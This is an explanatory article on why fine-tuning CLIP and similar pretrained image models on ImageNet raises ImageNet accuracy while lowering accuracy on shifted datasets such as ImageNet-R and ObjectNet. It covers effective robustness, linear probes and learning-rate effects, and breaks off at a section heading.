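# Why fine-tuning pretrained vision models on ImageNet raises ImageNet accuracy but lowers robustness on shifted datasets

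## Pretrained image models, ImageNet and how robustness is measured

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers now seldom train one from scratch. They start with a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on examples labelled from their own list. Much of what researchers know about fine-tuning comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that has been a standard benchmark for over a decade.

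Fine-tuning a strong pretrained model, such as OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP, on ImageNet raises its accuracy on new ImageNet photographs by many percentage points, but its accuracy on other datasets of the same kinds of object stays flat or falls. The usual explanation is that the new classifier learns shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training dataset but not in general. For example, a classifier might rely on a green pasture to recognize a cow. Evaluating this explanation requires some knowledge of how these models classify images, where the other datasets came from, and how robustness is measured.

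### ImageNet

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition, begun in 2010, that turned ImageNet into a benchmark. The commonly used version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The classes are nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Some are easy to tell apart, such as strawberry and lighthouse, while others are hard to distinguish, such as Norwich terrier and Norfolk terrier. The dataset's builders searched the web for candidate images and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to select those that showed the intended class.

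Each image has one label, even if it shows other objects. A classifier gives every class a score, and its answer is correct if the labeled class scores highest. ImageNet accuracy is the share of validation images it classifies correctly.

### CLIP's zero-shot classifier as a linear head

CLIP has no built-in list of classes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pairs of an image and its accompanying text, which they gathered from the internet by looking for texts that contained any of 500,000 search terms. They trained two networks together. An image encoder g turns a picture x into a vector g(x) of d numbers, and a text encoder h turns a caption s into a vector h(s) of the same length. Each training step computed the cosine similarity of every image vector with every text vector in a batch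 of N = 32,768 pairs. Training raised the similarities of the N true pairs and lowered the other N² − N.

CLIP can classify ImageNet images without training on ImageNet labels. Radford and colleagues write a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a {label}.", pass it through the text encoder, and assign each image to the class whose caption vector is closest to the image's vector. They call this a zero-shot classifier because it needs no training images from the task. The wording of the caption affects accuracy somewhat. The word "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each. The text paired with web images is also rarely a single word. Using the template instead of the class name alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, about the same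 as the original ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on all 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, write the zero-shot classifier out as algebra. Take the text vectors h(s₁), …, h(sₖ) of the k class captions and set them side by side as the columns of a d × k matrix W. The class scores are then

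f(x) = g(x)ᵀW

and the predicted class is the one with the largest entry. A last linear layer like this, which turns image features into one score per class, is the model's head. In CLIP's case the head happens to come from text. Radford and colleagues point out that it is a multinomial logistic regression with a few restrictions: the image vector and the columns of W all have length one, there is no bias term, and a single temperature constant scales the scores before a softmax turns them into probabilities. The temperature changes how confident the probabilities look but never which class comes first.

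A linear probe has the same form. It keeps the image encoder g frozen but replaces the W built from captions with a new W fitted to labelled training images. Both classifiers receive identical features for every image in any dataset. Class i scores higher than class j when g(x)ᵀ(wᵢ − wⱼ) is positive, where wᵢ and wⱼ are columns of W, so the boundary between any two classes is a flat surface in feature space. Training the probe can only move these boundaries, so a drop in accuracy on shifted datasets cannot come from damage to the features.

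End-to-end fine-tuning trains the weights of g along with W, so the features can also change. The linear probe is therefore the cleaner case for finding out what goes wrong, though end-to-end fine-tuning is common in practice.

Accuracy on the ImageNet validation set is often called "in-distribution accuracy", which fits a model trained on ImageNet but not zero-shot CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues call ImageNet the "reference" distribution instead, and "reference accuracy" is the safer term when comparing both kinds of model.

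### The shifted test sets

A shifted test set uses some or all of ImageNet's classes, with images gathered in a different way. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts, which consist of unmodified images, from synthetic ones, which researchers make by adding noise, blur or adversarial perturbations to existing images. Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Across the models tested, robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness on ImageNetV2, a natural test set (r = 0.24), and robustness to adversarial attacks did not correlate with it (r = −0.05). Work on fine-tuning CLIP mostly relies on five natural test sets.

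ImageNetV2 is the closest to the original ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection process as faithfully as they could. They took Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period, matched the original queries, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. Model accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 points. Image selection seems to account for much of the drop, since keeping only the easiest images in the candidate pool restored the original accuracies almost exactly.

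Two test sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, change the style of the images. ImageNet's builders had asked for photographs only, with no paintings or drawings. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected renditions of objects, such as cartoons, origami, embroidery, sculptures, toys and tattoos. They searched Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", had Mechanical Turk workers select the images that matched the class, and had graduate students check the result. They used only 200 classes, partly because renditions are easier to find for some objects, such as strawberries, than for others, such as radiators, and partly so that errors would be more serious than confusing two breeds of terrier. A ResNet-50 that correctly classifies 92.1% of ordinary ImageNet images in those 200 classes gets 36.1% on ImageNet-R. For ImageNet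 Sketch, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, queried 100 images for each of the 1,000 classes and cleaned them by hand to leave 50. Where a class had too few, they added flipped and rotated copies.

ObjectNet consists of photographs, as ImageNet does, but varies how and where objects appear. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions that randomised the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. They wanted to break the usual links between an object and its surroundings. ImageNet mostly shows chairs upright and on typical backgrounds, whereas an ObjectNet chair may lie on its side. The ImageNet classifiers they tested did 40–45% worse on ObjectNet, even though its objects are largely centred and unobstructed, which by itself should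 make the task easier. Of the shifted datasets, ObjectNet comes closest to directly testing whether classifiers rely on background and pose as shortcuts.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from images that were difficult for a particular model. They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and discarded every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, or for which it gave the right class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after this filter, and after further thinning the researchers selected 80 by hand. They estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, while DenseNet-121, a network not used in the filtering, gets about 2% right.

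Researchers often use two video datasets alongside these five. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built them from the video collections ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*. They drew one anchor frame at random from each video, took up to ten frames on either side, and had human reviewers discard neighbours that did not look like the anchor. The pm-0 score is accuracy on the anchors. The pm-10 score counts a clip as right only if the model classifies the anchor and all its remaining neighbours correctly, so it also measures how much predictions change between near-identical images.

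| Test set | Size | ImageNet classes covered | Main difference from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 images | 1,000 | A repeat of the original collection |
| ImageNet Sketch | 50,000 images | 1,000 | Sketches |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images | 200 | Paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 images in 313 classes | 113 | Random background, rotation and viewpoint |
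| ImageNet-A | 7,500 images | 200 | Only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |
| ImageNet-Vid | 1,109 anchor frames | 293, merged into 30 | Video frames |
| Youtube-BB | 2,030 anchor frames | 229, merged into 22 | Video frames |

ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's classes, so a model's accuracy on it is comparable only with its accuracy on ImageNet images from those same classes. Recent work such as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still makes the comparison this way. The video datasets have broader classes than ImageNet, and the standard method gives each broad class the highest score among the ImageNet classes that fall under it. This can work poorly when those ImageNet classes cover little of the broad class. Radford and colleagues note that for "person" in Youtube-BB, the only ImageNet classes available are baseball player, bridegroom and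 scuba diver.

Average robustness also depends on which datasets are included. Radford and colleagues average over all seven in the table, using the mean of the pm-0 and pm-10 scores for each video dataset. Taori and colleagues also report seven natural shifts, but they count each video dataset twice, once per score, and put ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch in an appendix.

### Effective robustness

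Every ordinary model does worse on the shifted sets than on ImageNet, and better ImageNet models tend to do better everywhere. A higher shifted accuracy may therefore mean only that the model is better in general. Taori and colleagues set out to separate the two effects with a testbed of 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. It includes 78 "standard" models, trained on ImageNet alone with no special attention to robustness, along with 86 that use some robustness technique and 30 trained on substantially more data. (The three groups, as printed, add up to only 194.)

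The standard models fell close to a straight line on a plot of shifted accuracy against reference accuracy. The fit is best after a logit transform of both axes, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.41 and going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75, which reflects how much harder the last errors are to remove. The line explains nearly all the variation on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00 to two decimals), most of it on ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid anchors (0.95 each), and somewhat less on the Youtube-BB anchors (0.83).

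This line serves as the baseline. Taori and colleagues fit it to the standard models only, separately for each shifted set, with reference accuracy computed on the matching classes:

logit(acc_shift) ≈ m · logit(acc_ref) + c

Undoing the transform gives a function β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary ImageNet-trained model whose reference accuracy is x. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above that expectation:

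ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ref(f))

A standard model typically has ρ near zero. Because of how its makers filtered ImageNet-A, the baseline for that dataset consists of two lines that meet at the ResNet-50. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A, while for stronger models each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A.

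The definition assumes that a drop in accuracy reflects a weakness in the model rather than bad labels or images that are impossible to classify. Taori and colleagues support this assumption by choosing test sets that people have reviewed and by citing evidence that humans do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

A simpler quantity is the change in shifted accuracy after an intervention, τ = acc_shift(after) − acc_shift(before), which they call relative robustness. The two measures can move in opposite directions, and much confusion about fine-tuning comes from mixing them up. Suppose a classifier scores 76% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues fitted a line to their untransformed ImageNetV2 results, acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2, which predicts about 64% for this classifier, so ρ is about +6. If fine-tuning then raises its accuracy to 85% on ImageNet and 75%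 on ImageNetV2, the line predicts about 74%, and ρ falls to about +1. So τ is +5, but effective robustness has fallen by about five points. Had shifted accuracy stayed at 70%, τ would be zero and ρ about −4.

So effective robustness can fall even when a model's shifted accuracy rises, if it rises by less than the line predicts. Effective robustness can also rise when shifted accuracy falls. On the worst-frame score for ImageNet-Vid, ResNet-50 models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average ρ of +4.3 points but were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. They were above the line only because their reference accuracy had dropped so far. For this reason, Taori and colleagues call an intervention useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

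Most robustness techniques left models on the line for the natural shifts, so by that standard they did not improve robustness. Training on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as one image in 32, lowered accuracy but kept models on the ImageNetV2 line. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though its gains on ImageNetV2 were small. The largest gain among the stronger models was about 2 points, and a network pretrained on 300 million Google images showed none. On ImageNet-R, some models trained with extra data scored as much as 29 points above the line, but their training data may well have contained renditions. One augmentation method, DeepAugment combined with AugMix, gained about 11 points on ImageNet-R but nothing on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Robustness in this sense depends on both the model and the test set, and an average over several test sets can hide a large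 gain on one of them.

According to Wortsman and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP was the first model to be much more accurate on all five main shifted datasets than the line predicts from its ImageNet accuracy. Most of that advantage disappears when a linear probe trained on ImageNet replaces the text-derived head.

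## The original measurement on CLIP

Radford and colleagues trained this probe to test whether training on ImageNet makes classifiers fragile. Their best zero-shot classifier scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as a ResNet-101, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, but it was far more accurate on the shifted test sets. They estimated that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. The ResNet-101's training on ImageNet might explain the difference, but CLIP also had much larger and more varied training data, and it learned from text. Either of these might make a model robust even if it were later trained on ImageNet. So they kept CLIP's image encoder, fitted a new head to ImageNet, and measured accuracy again.

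### The two heads

The encoder was CLIP's largest Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Its name, ViT-L/14@336px, records that it takes images 336 pixels wide. On ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, Radford and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. If zᵢ is the feature vector of image i, yᵢ its label and V the matrix of weights, the fit minimises

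−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | zᵢ) + λ‖V‖²

where p is the softmax of the class scores zᵢᵀV. The strength of the penalty, λ, is the only setting to tune, which Radford and colleagues give as an advantage of linear probes when comparing many models. They searched a grid of 96 steps between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶ and kept the value with the best accuracy on held-out images. For ImageNet, the held-out images came from the training set. Nothing in the procedure rewarded accuracy on sketches, sculptures or chairs lying on their sides.

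CLIP's image encoder ends with a linear projection P, which turns a vector z of 1,024 numbers into the 768 numbers that CLIP compares with text. The zero-shot classifier uses the output of this projection, while the logistic regression probe uses z itself. The zero-shot classifier is still a linear head on z, with PᵀW as its weights, because its scores are proportional to (Pz)ᵀW = zᵀ(PᵀW). (CLIP also scales each image vector to length one, but this multiplies all of an image's class scores by the same number and doesn't change their order.) The logistic regression could therefore have arrived at the same decisions as the zero-shot classifier, and it could also use information in z that the projection discards.

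### Accuracy on each dataset

ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, matching the best result of 2018. Radford and colleagues estimate that a gain of this size had taken the field about three years. The table compares the probe with the zero-shot classifier and the ResNet-101. Wortsman and colleagues report both CLIP classifiers' results using ImageNet's class names, which makes the ObjectNet figures comparable.

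| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe | Change from zero-shot to probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 84.2 | −4.7 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 70.0 | 66.2 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 57.4 | −2.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.2 | 75.3 | −1.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 32.5 | 73.3 | 71.8 | −1.5 |

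Accuracy fell by 0.5 points on ImageNet-Vid and rose by 0.6 points on Youtube-BB, the two video datasets. Radford and colleagues call these changes insignificant. Average accuracy across all seven shifted datasets fell by about one point.

Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 but fell by an average of 3.3 points on the other four image datasets. ImageNetV2's makers copied ImageNet's collection process, so the probe's gain extends only to new photographs collected in the same way. This also rules out the simplest kind of overfitting, because a probe that had only memorised its training images would not have improved on ImageNet's validation images or on photographs that other researchers collected years later.

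The probe made 39% fewer errors than the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet and 19% fewer on ImageNetV2. But it made 42% more errors on ImageNet-R, where the zero-shot classifier was wrong on only 11.1% of images. It also made 13% more on ObjectNet, 8% more on ImageNet-A and 7% more on ImageNet Sketch. Even the smallest drop in accuracy, 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, is probably too large to be chance, because the sampling error of each accuracy is about half a point with 7,500 images.

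The size of the drops depends on how one trains the probe. Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same CLIP model with their own code. Their probe reached 85.2% on ImageNet and averaged 72.6% over the five shifted sets, where their zero-shot classifier averaged 73.4%. Accuracy on every dataset moved in the same direction as before, but the average fell by only 0.8 points, about half the original drop. It is safer to conclude only that nine more points of ImageNet accuracy brought no gain in average shifted accuracy, because the exact size of the loss is less certain.

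### Effective robustness before and after

The small loss of 1.5 points is consistent with Radford and colleagues' statement that the probe's robustness benefit is "almost entirely gone". The statement concerns effective robustness, which is measured against a baseline that rises with ImageNet accuracy.

An invented baseline makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that ordinary ImageNet models obeyed

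logit(acc_shift) = logit(acc_ref) − 1

For the zero-shot classifier, logit(0.762) is 1.164. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.164, which converts back to an expected shifted accuracy of 54.1%. For the probe, logit(0.854) is 1.766. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.766, which converts back to 68.3%.

| | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| Shifted accuracy, five-set average | 73.3 | 71.8 | −1.5 |
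| Shifted accuracy expected from the invented baseline | 54.1 | 68.3 | +14.2 |
| Effective robustness | 19.2 | 3.5 | −15.7 |

Effective robustness drops by 15.7 points, but the classifier's accuracy on the shifted images falls by only 1.5 points. The other 14.2 points come from the rise in the baseline, because an ordinary model with the same ImageNet gain would be expected to improve by that much on the shifted images.

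Effective robustness falls even on ImageNetV2, where the probe is more accurate than the zero-shot classifier. It drops from 5.7 points to 1.3, measured against the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to real models.

The invented line understates zero-shot CLIP's lead. The ResNet-101, a real model with the same ImageNet accuracy, averages 32.5% on the five shifted sets, about 41 points below zero-shot CLIP. Some of that lead arises because ImageNet-A was built from images that a similar network got wrong. Without ImageNet-A, the lead is 32 points.

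Radford and colleagues also list two earlier models that were more accurate on ImageNet than the probe, both trained on extra data. A ResNeXt network pretrained on Instagram photographs scored 86.4% on ImageNet and averaged 68.7% on the five shifted sets. An EfficientNet trained with the Noisy Student method, which adds a large collection of unlabelled images, scored 88.3% and averaged 71.2%. The probe scored 85.4% and averaged 71.8%, and Radford and colleagues describe its effective robustness as similar to that of the best earlier ImageNet models. CLIP's lead shrank from about 40 points to a few partly because these models are much tougher competitors than the ResNet-101, which had no extra data, and not only because of the probe.

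### From one image per class to the whole training set

Radford and colleagues also fitted probes to the same encoder's features using 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 ImageNet images per class, as well as the full training set of roughly 1,280 per class. The few-shot probes had higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models. This advantage shrank as the number of training images grew, and most of it was gone with the full training set.

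The series starts with a one-shot probe rather than zero-shot CLIP. The logistic regression doesn't use the text-derived head, so this probe has to learn all 1,000 classes from 1,000 photographs. Adding images raises accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, but effective robustness falls because shifted accuracy rises more slowly than the baseline does. Radford and colleagues report that using less ImageNet data raises effective robustness but lowers relative robustness.

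The most informative comparison in the series is at 16 images per class, where the probe matches zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet accuracy but is less accurate on the shifted datasets. Any baseline predicts the same shifted accuracy for two classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy, so the difference between them does not depend on the choice of baseline.

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) gives figures for 16-shot probes on four smaller CLIP models, trained by Radford and colleagues' method. On the most accurate of the four, ViT-B/16, the probe scored 65.9% on ImageNet against 66.7% for the zero-shot classifier. On the shifted sets it was far behind:

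| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 16-shot probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 65.9 | −0.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.8 | 56.3 | −4.6 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 46.2 | 34.8 | −11.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8 | 35.7 | −12.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 58.4 | −15.5 |

The other three models showed the same pattern, with losses of 17 to 21 points on ImageNet-R and no more than 2.5 on ImageNet.

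These losses are several times larger than those of the fully trained probe on the larger model. A better explanation for the few-shot losses than fitting ImageNet too closely is that the probe discarded a good head and had too little data to learn another. If close fitting were the only cause, we would expect the smallest losses with the least training data. The text-derived head drew on 400 million captioned images, many of which were not photographs. Sixteen photographs of a lighthouse hold little information about which features identify a lighthouse in a woodcut. As the training set grows, the probe recovers much of this loss, and the effect of any shortcuts it learns would have to appear in the loss that remains.

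The same paper shows that training on 16 labelled images per class need not cause this harm. Its method, CoOp, keeps CLIP's text encoder and uses the labelled images only to tune a few vectors that replace the words "a photo of a" in every caption. With four such vectors, ViT-B/16's accuracy rose to 71.7% on ImageNet and by 1.2 to 3.7 points on each of the four shifted sets. Both methods had access to ImageNet labels, but the probe could place each class boundary anywhere in feature space, while CoOp could move the boundaries only by changing these vectors.

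### The cheating hypothesis

*OpenAI's CLIP*, the web page that introduced the model, notes that vision systems often do much worse in use than their benchmark scores suggest. OpenAI conjectured that the models "cheat" by optimising only for the benchmark, like a student who passes an exam by "studying only the questions on past years' exams". Zero-shot CLIP cannot cheat in this way because it never trains on the benchmark's data. To test this "cheating hypothesis", the researchers fitted the linear probe on ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy rose by almost 10% on ImageNet but did not improve on average across the seven other datasets.

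The analogy fits the absence of a gain better than it fits the losses, since a student who drills on past papers does not normally forget the rest of the subject. Because the probe replaces the text-derived head instead of adding to it, it is more like a second student with equally good eyesight who has never taken the course and has only the past papers to learn from. That student might do badly on a different exam because they rely on tricks, or simply because the past papers left things out.

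Radford and colleagues were more careful in the paper. They describe the common view that deep networks exploit spurious correlations, another name for shortcuts, and say that a zero-shot model should intuitively be unable to exploit those of a dataset it never trained on. After reporting the probe, they ask whether its gain comes mainly from such correlations, whether the effect is peculiar to CLIP, ImageNet and these test sets, and whether it would also appear with end-to-end fine-tuning. They answer, "We do not have confident answers to these questions at this time." In slides for a 2021 conference, they summarised the finding as "Adapting to ImageNet does not help robustness", without naming a cause.

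They also caution that the zero-shot classifier can still exploit spurious correlations that its pretraining data share with the test data. Suppose that web images of some animal and the ImageNet-R images of it tend to have the same plain background. A zero-shot classifier could use the background to classify both correctly. A probe trained on ImageNet photographs, where the background differs, would stop using this shortcut, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R would fall as a result. The accuracies alone can't distinguish this from the usual explanation, in which the probe learns a new shortcut.

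Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what CLIP has seen. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) leaves CLIP out of the models that define its baseline because it is unclear which datasets are in-distribution for it. Radford and colleagues think that CLIP's strength on ImageNet-R probably reflects the large amount of creative content in its pretraining data. The probe also lost the most accuracy on ImageNet-R, as one would expect if fitting a head to photographs alone sacrificed some of what CLIP had learned about art. That explanation does not carry over easily to ObjectNet, which consists of photographs and where the probe still lost 3.8 points. Shortcuts are a more plausible explanation there, because ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses and against unusual backgrounds.

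The zero-shot head is not entirely independent of ImageNet either. Radford and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they used large validation sets while developing their prompts, and the captions they averaged for ImageNet include one for an origami version of each object, which is one of the styles in ImageNet-R. Moving from the zero-shot head to the one trained on ImageNet labels replaces captions with labels, varied web images with ImageNet photographs, and the everyday meanings of class names with the classes as ImageNet's annotators applied them. Any of these changes could produce a gain on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 that does not carry over to the other sets.

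Since the encoder was frozen, the losses on ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A must come from the head that ImageNet training produced. A single before-and-after comparison on one encoder cannot explain why training produced that head. Total accuracy also does not show which images the two heads classified differently. Wortsman and colleagues found that the heads often disagree on images that one of them gets right, both on ImageNet and on the shifted sets, so a net loss of 4.7 points may combine many corrections with a larger number of new errors. Radford and colleagues called the probe an initial experiment and urged the makers of three other families of pretrained models, which researchers usually released only after fine-tuning on ImageNet, to run the same comparison.

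## The same comparison on other models and with all weights trained

Radford and colleagues left open whether the loss of robustness was specific to CLIP and whether it would also appear with end-to-end fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues addressed both questions by fine-tuning several pretrained models, training either a new head alone or the whole network, and testing the results on the same five shifted datasets.

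### Training all of CLIP's weights

For the end-to-end run, they attached the zero-shot head to CLIP's image encoder, so the network initially made the same predictions as the zero-shot classifier. They then trained the head and all the encoder's weights for ten epochs (passes through ImageNet's training images). The table compares the result with their own zero-shot classifier and linear probe on the same model, ViT-L/14@336px.

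| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Training the encoder as well as the classifier gave accuracy one point higher than the probe on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets was four points lower. This larger loss appears only when the features can change, which suggests that fine-tuning distorts them.

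The extra damage from end-to-end fine-tuning varies by dataset. Its accuracy was 10.7 points below the probe's on ImageNet-A and 5.5 points below on ImageNet-R, but only 0.8 points below on ImageNet Sketch. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so a network will do badly on it if its mistakes become more like those of ordinary ImageNet models, whatever the cause of those mistakes. Without ImageNet-A, end-to-end fine-tuning lowers the average by 2.9 points from the zero-shot level instead of 4.8.

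The smaller ViT-B/16 followed the same pattern. End-to-end fine-tuning raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3% but lowered its average accuracy on the shifted datasets from 58.1% to 53.8%. Accuracy fell by about 13 points on ImageNet-A and 12 on ImageNet-R. A linear probe reached 79.9% on ImageNet and 57.2% on the shifted datasets.

Five years later, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found the same result in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. When they fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.7%, but its average accuracy on four shifted datasets, which did not include ObjectNet, fell 6.8 points, from 72.0% to 65.2%. The model that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned end to end lost 4.5 points on the same four datasets.

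### How much depends on the learning rate

The loss of robustness varies widely with the training settings. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, seems to matter most. Wortsman and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁵ and again at 3·10⁻⁶. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under distribution shift.

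A gap of 0.3 points is about 150 of the 50,000 validation images, so someone choosing between these models by ImageNet accuracy would have almost no reason to prefer either and could easily pick the less robust one. Choosing hyperparameters by ImageNet accuracy can also reduce robustness. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy on the shifted datasets by 8. Stronger data augmentation, with random crops, flips and colour changes, gave similar trends.

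The higher of those two rates produced ViT-B/16's scores of 81.3% and 53.8%. Working backwards from these scores gives an estimate for the gentlest run of roughly 76% on ImageNet and 62% on the shifted sets, both above the zero-shot model's 68.3% and 58.1%. If this estimate is right, a small amount of ImageNet training improves CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and, on average, on the shifted sets, and the harm comes from training further to gain the last few points of ImageNet accuracy.

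Other training recipes also avoid lowering this model's average accuracy on the shifted datasets. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, report that zero-shot ViT-B/16 averages 58.4% on these datasets. LP-FT, which fits a linear probe first and then trains all the weights from there, reaches 59.9%. FLYP, which fine-tunes with CLIP's original image-text objective, reaches 59.5%. Although LP-FT raised the average, it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.7% to 72.8%.

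So the 4.8-point drop on the larger model applies to one training recipe. The choice of recipe matters less for a linear probe because its loss function is convex, and training runs that reach the optimum arrive at the same solution wherever they start. Wortsman and colleagues found that two probes fitted to the same data made nearly identical predictions.

### ALIGN, BASIC and a model trained without captions

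Wortsman and colleagues then repeated the comparison on three models other than CLIP. Two of them, Google's ALIGN and BASIC, were also trained on pairs of images and texts, but from other datasets. The third, a ViT-H/14, was trained without captions to classify the images in JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million images in about 18,000 classes.

A model without a text encoder can't build a head from class names, so the researchers matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to JFT classes by hand and copied the weights for those classes from the JFT head. The resulting classifier is zero-shot in that nobody fitted it to ImageNet images. The researchers counted every image of the 27 unmatched classes as an error, before and after fine-tuning.

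| Pretrained model | Zero-shot: ImageNet | Zero-shot: shifted | Probe: ImageNet | Probe: shifted | End-to-end: ImageNet | End-to-end: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 58.1 | 79.9 | 57.2 | 81.3 | 53.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 76.6 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 72.6 | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 | 74.6 | 85.1 | 73.1 | 88.2 | 75.0 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 72.9 | 65.3 | 84.0 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 69.8 |
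| BASIC-M | 81.4 | 74.5 | – | – | 86.2 | 73.2 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 | 84.1 | – | – | 87.5 | 76.3 |

ALIGN's linear probe behaves almost exactly like CLIP's. It gains 5.6 points on ImageNetV2 and loses between 2.1 and 4.3 points on each of the other four datasets. The effect is therefore not specific to CLIP or its training data.

The JFT model is the exception. Its probe gains 9.0 points on ImageNetV2 and about one point each on ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet, and its only loss is 0.8 points on ImageNet-R. This may be because the model was pretrained on labels instead of captions, or because its starting head was worse. That head was made by copying weights between two lists of classes that don't quite match, which probably works less well than using good captions. Training on ImageNet labels could then have fixed mistakes unrelated to robustness.

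End-to-end fine-tuning gives less consistent results. The shifted average rises by 4.5 points for the JFT model and 0.4 for ALIGN, though ALIGN still loses 6.2 points on ObjectNet and 3.6 on ImageNet-R. The average falls by 1.3 points for BASIC-M and 7.8 for BASIC-L. BASIC-L had the highest zero-shot accuracy of the six models, so it had the most accuracy to lose, and it is the only one that got worse even on ImageNetV2, from 80.5% to 79.8%. Starting accuracy does not explain the whole pattern, since ALIGN started slightly above the larger CLIP model and its average did not fall.

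The fine-tuning settings also differed between models. The researchers used a maximum learning rate of 3·10⁻⁵ for CLIP but 5·10⁻⁶, six times lower, for ALIGN and the JFT model. The learning rate strongly affected ViT-B/16, so the better results of ALIGN and the JFT model may be due as much to the lower rate as to their pretraining. The BASIC runs used a contrastive loss, trained the text encoder along with the image encoder, and used only half of ImageNet's training images. These end-to-end results show that models other than CLIP can also lose much of their robustness, but they do not support a ranking of the models.

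### How effective robustness fades during training

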